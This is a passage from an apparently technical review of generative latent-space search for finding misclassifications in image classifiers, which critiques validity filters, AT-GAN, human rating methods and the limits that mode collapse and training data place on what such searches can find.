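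An auxiliary classifier at least evaluates the image itself, but as *AT-GAN* points out, assigning the intended class to an image doesn't guarantee that the image is realistic. Classifiers have to choose one of their classes for every input, and researchers have long known that some meaningless patterns receive a confident label. It is also unclear how much the auxiliary classifier helps. Song and colleagues gave it no weight in their digit attacks, so it can't explain the 86.6% and 88.8%. They used it for house numbers and faces, but didn't report the results of the same search without it.

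A second classifier used to filter out invalid inputs can also reject real errors. Most of the digit images that fooled Clare and Correia's first classifier also fooled a separate network. Some of those images were invalid, but if most were valid, a filter like that network would have discarded many of the errors that an evaluator wants to find.

*AT-GAN* replaces the search with a second generator, trained to fool the target classifier while producing nearly the same image as the original generator does for the same code. A theorem in the paper shows that the two generators' outputs have the same distribution in the limit where their images become identical. In that limit, though, the new generator would fool the classifier no more often than the original. The paper marks some of its own images and some from Song and colleagues' method as unrealistic, but its main experiments include no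 human ratings to show how common such images are.

Riccio and Tonella suggest using a generative model to supply new images, a validator to remove the invalid ones, and then a slight pixel attack to produce the errors. The resulting images could differ from every existing image, and the attack would be too small to change their true class. However, any invalid images the validator missed would remain, and the errors would again depend on pixel noise, which latent search was meant to avoid.

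People remain the best judges, but their answers depend on the question. Merabishvili and colleagues asked them whether an image showed a named class, yes or no. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 could get a "yes" for either class, whereas choosing from a list of digits would force people to pick one. Searches that stop as soon as the classifier's label changes are especially likely to end on such ambiguous images.

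Checking whether the images are valid costs less than it seems, because an evaluator can check a random sample. With 400 images, the estimated share of valid ones is usually within five percentage points of the true share. A sample of that size would have given a useful estimate of how many of the 3.5 million misclassified images that Nesmachnow and Toutouh counted were real errors. However, each class needs its own sample if validity varies between classes as much as it did for Song and colleagues' digits.

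### Errors that the generator can't produce

Human checks remove false errors from the results, but they can't add errors that the search missed. Song and colleagues point out that with an ideal generator, one could in principle list every unrestricted adversarial example by going through all the codes. A real generator reproduces only some of the legitimate images, so a latent search can't find errors among the rest.

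GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator learns to make only a few of the kinds of image in its training data. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of their networks carefully to avoid it, and they mention doubts about whether GANs learn the full distribution. VAEs tend to produce blurred images. In Maryam and colleagues' VAE search, the classifier recognised only 14 of the 100 teddy bear images meant as starting points. The search fooled the classifier from all 14, but that 100% success rate is little evidence of how the classifier would handle the teddy bears that the VAE could not draw well enough to use. Truncation deliberately narrows the range of generated images further.

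The training data also limits which errors the search can find. Maryam and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each generator on the classifier's own training data, which is fair for comparing generators but gives both networks the same gaps. DeepXplore's digits show the kind of error that a generator can miss as a result. People recognised 75 of them, and 92% of those kept their class, so about 69 were real errors. Where the error depended on a grey background, a generator trained only on black backgrounds would be unlikely to reproduce it, whichever search method changed its latent code.

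A latent search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is reliable. An evaluator could measure part of what the search misses by collecting real images that the classifier gets wrong, encoding and decoding them, and checking whether the decoded images still show the same thing and whether the classifier still misclassifies them. If most fail this check, the generator is missing errors that already occur in practice.
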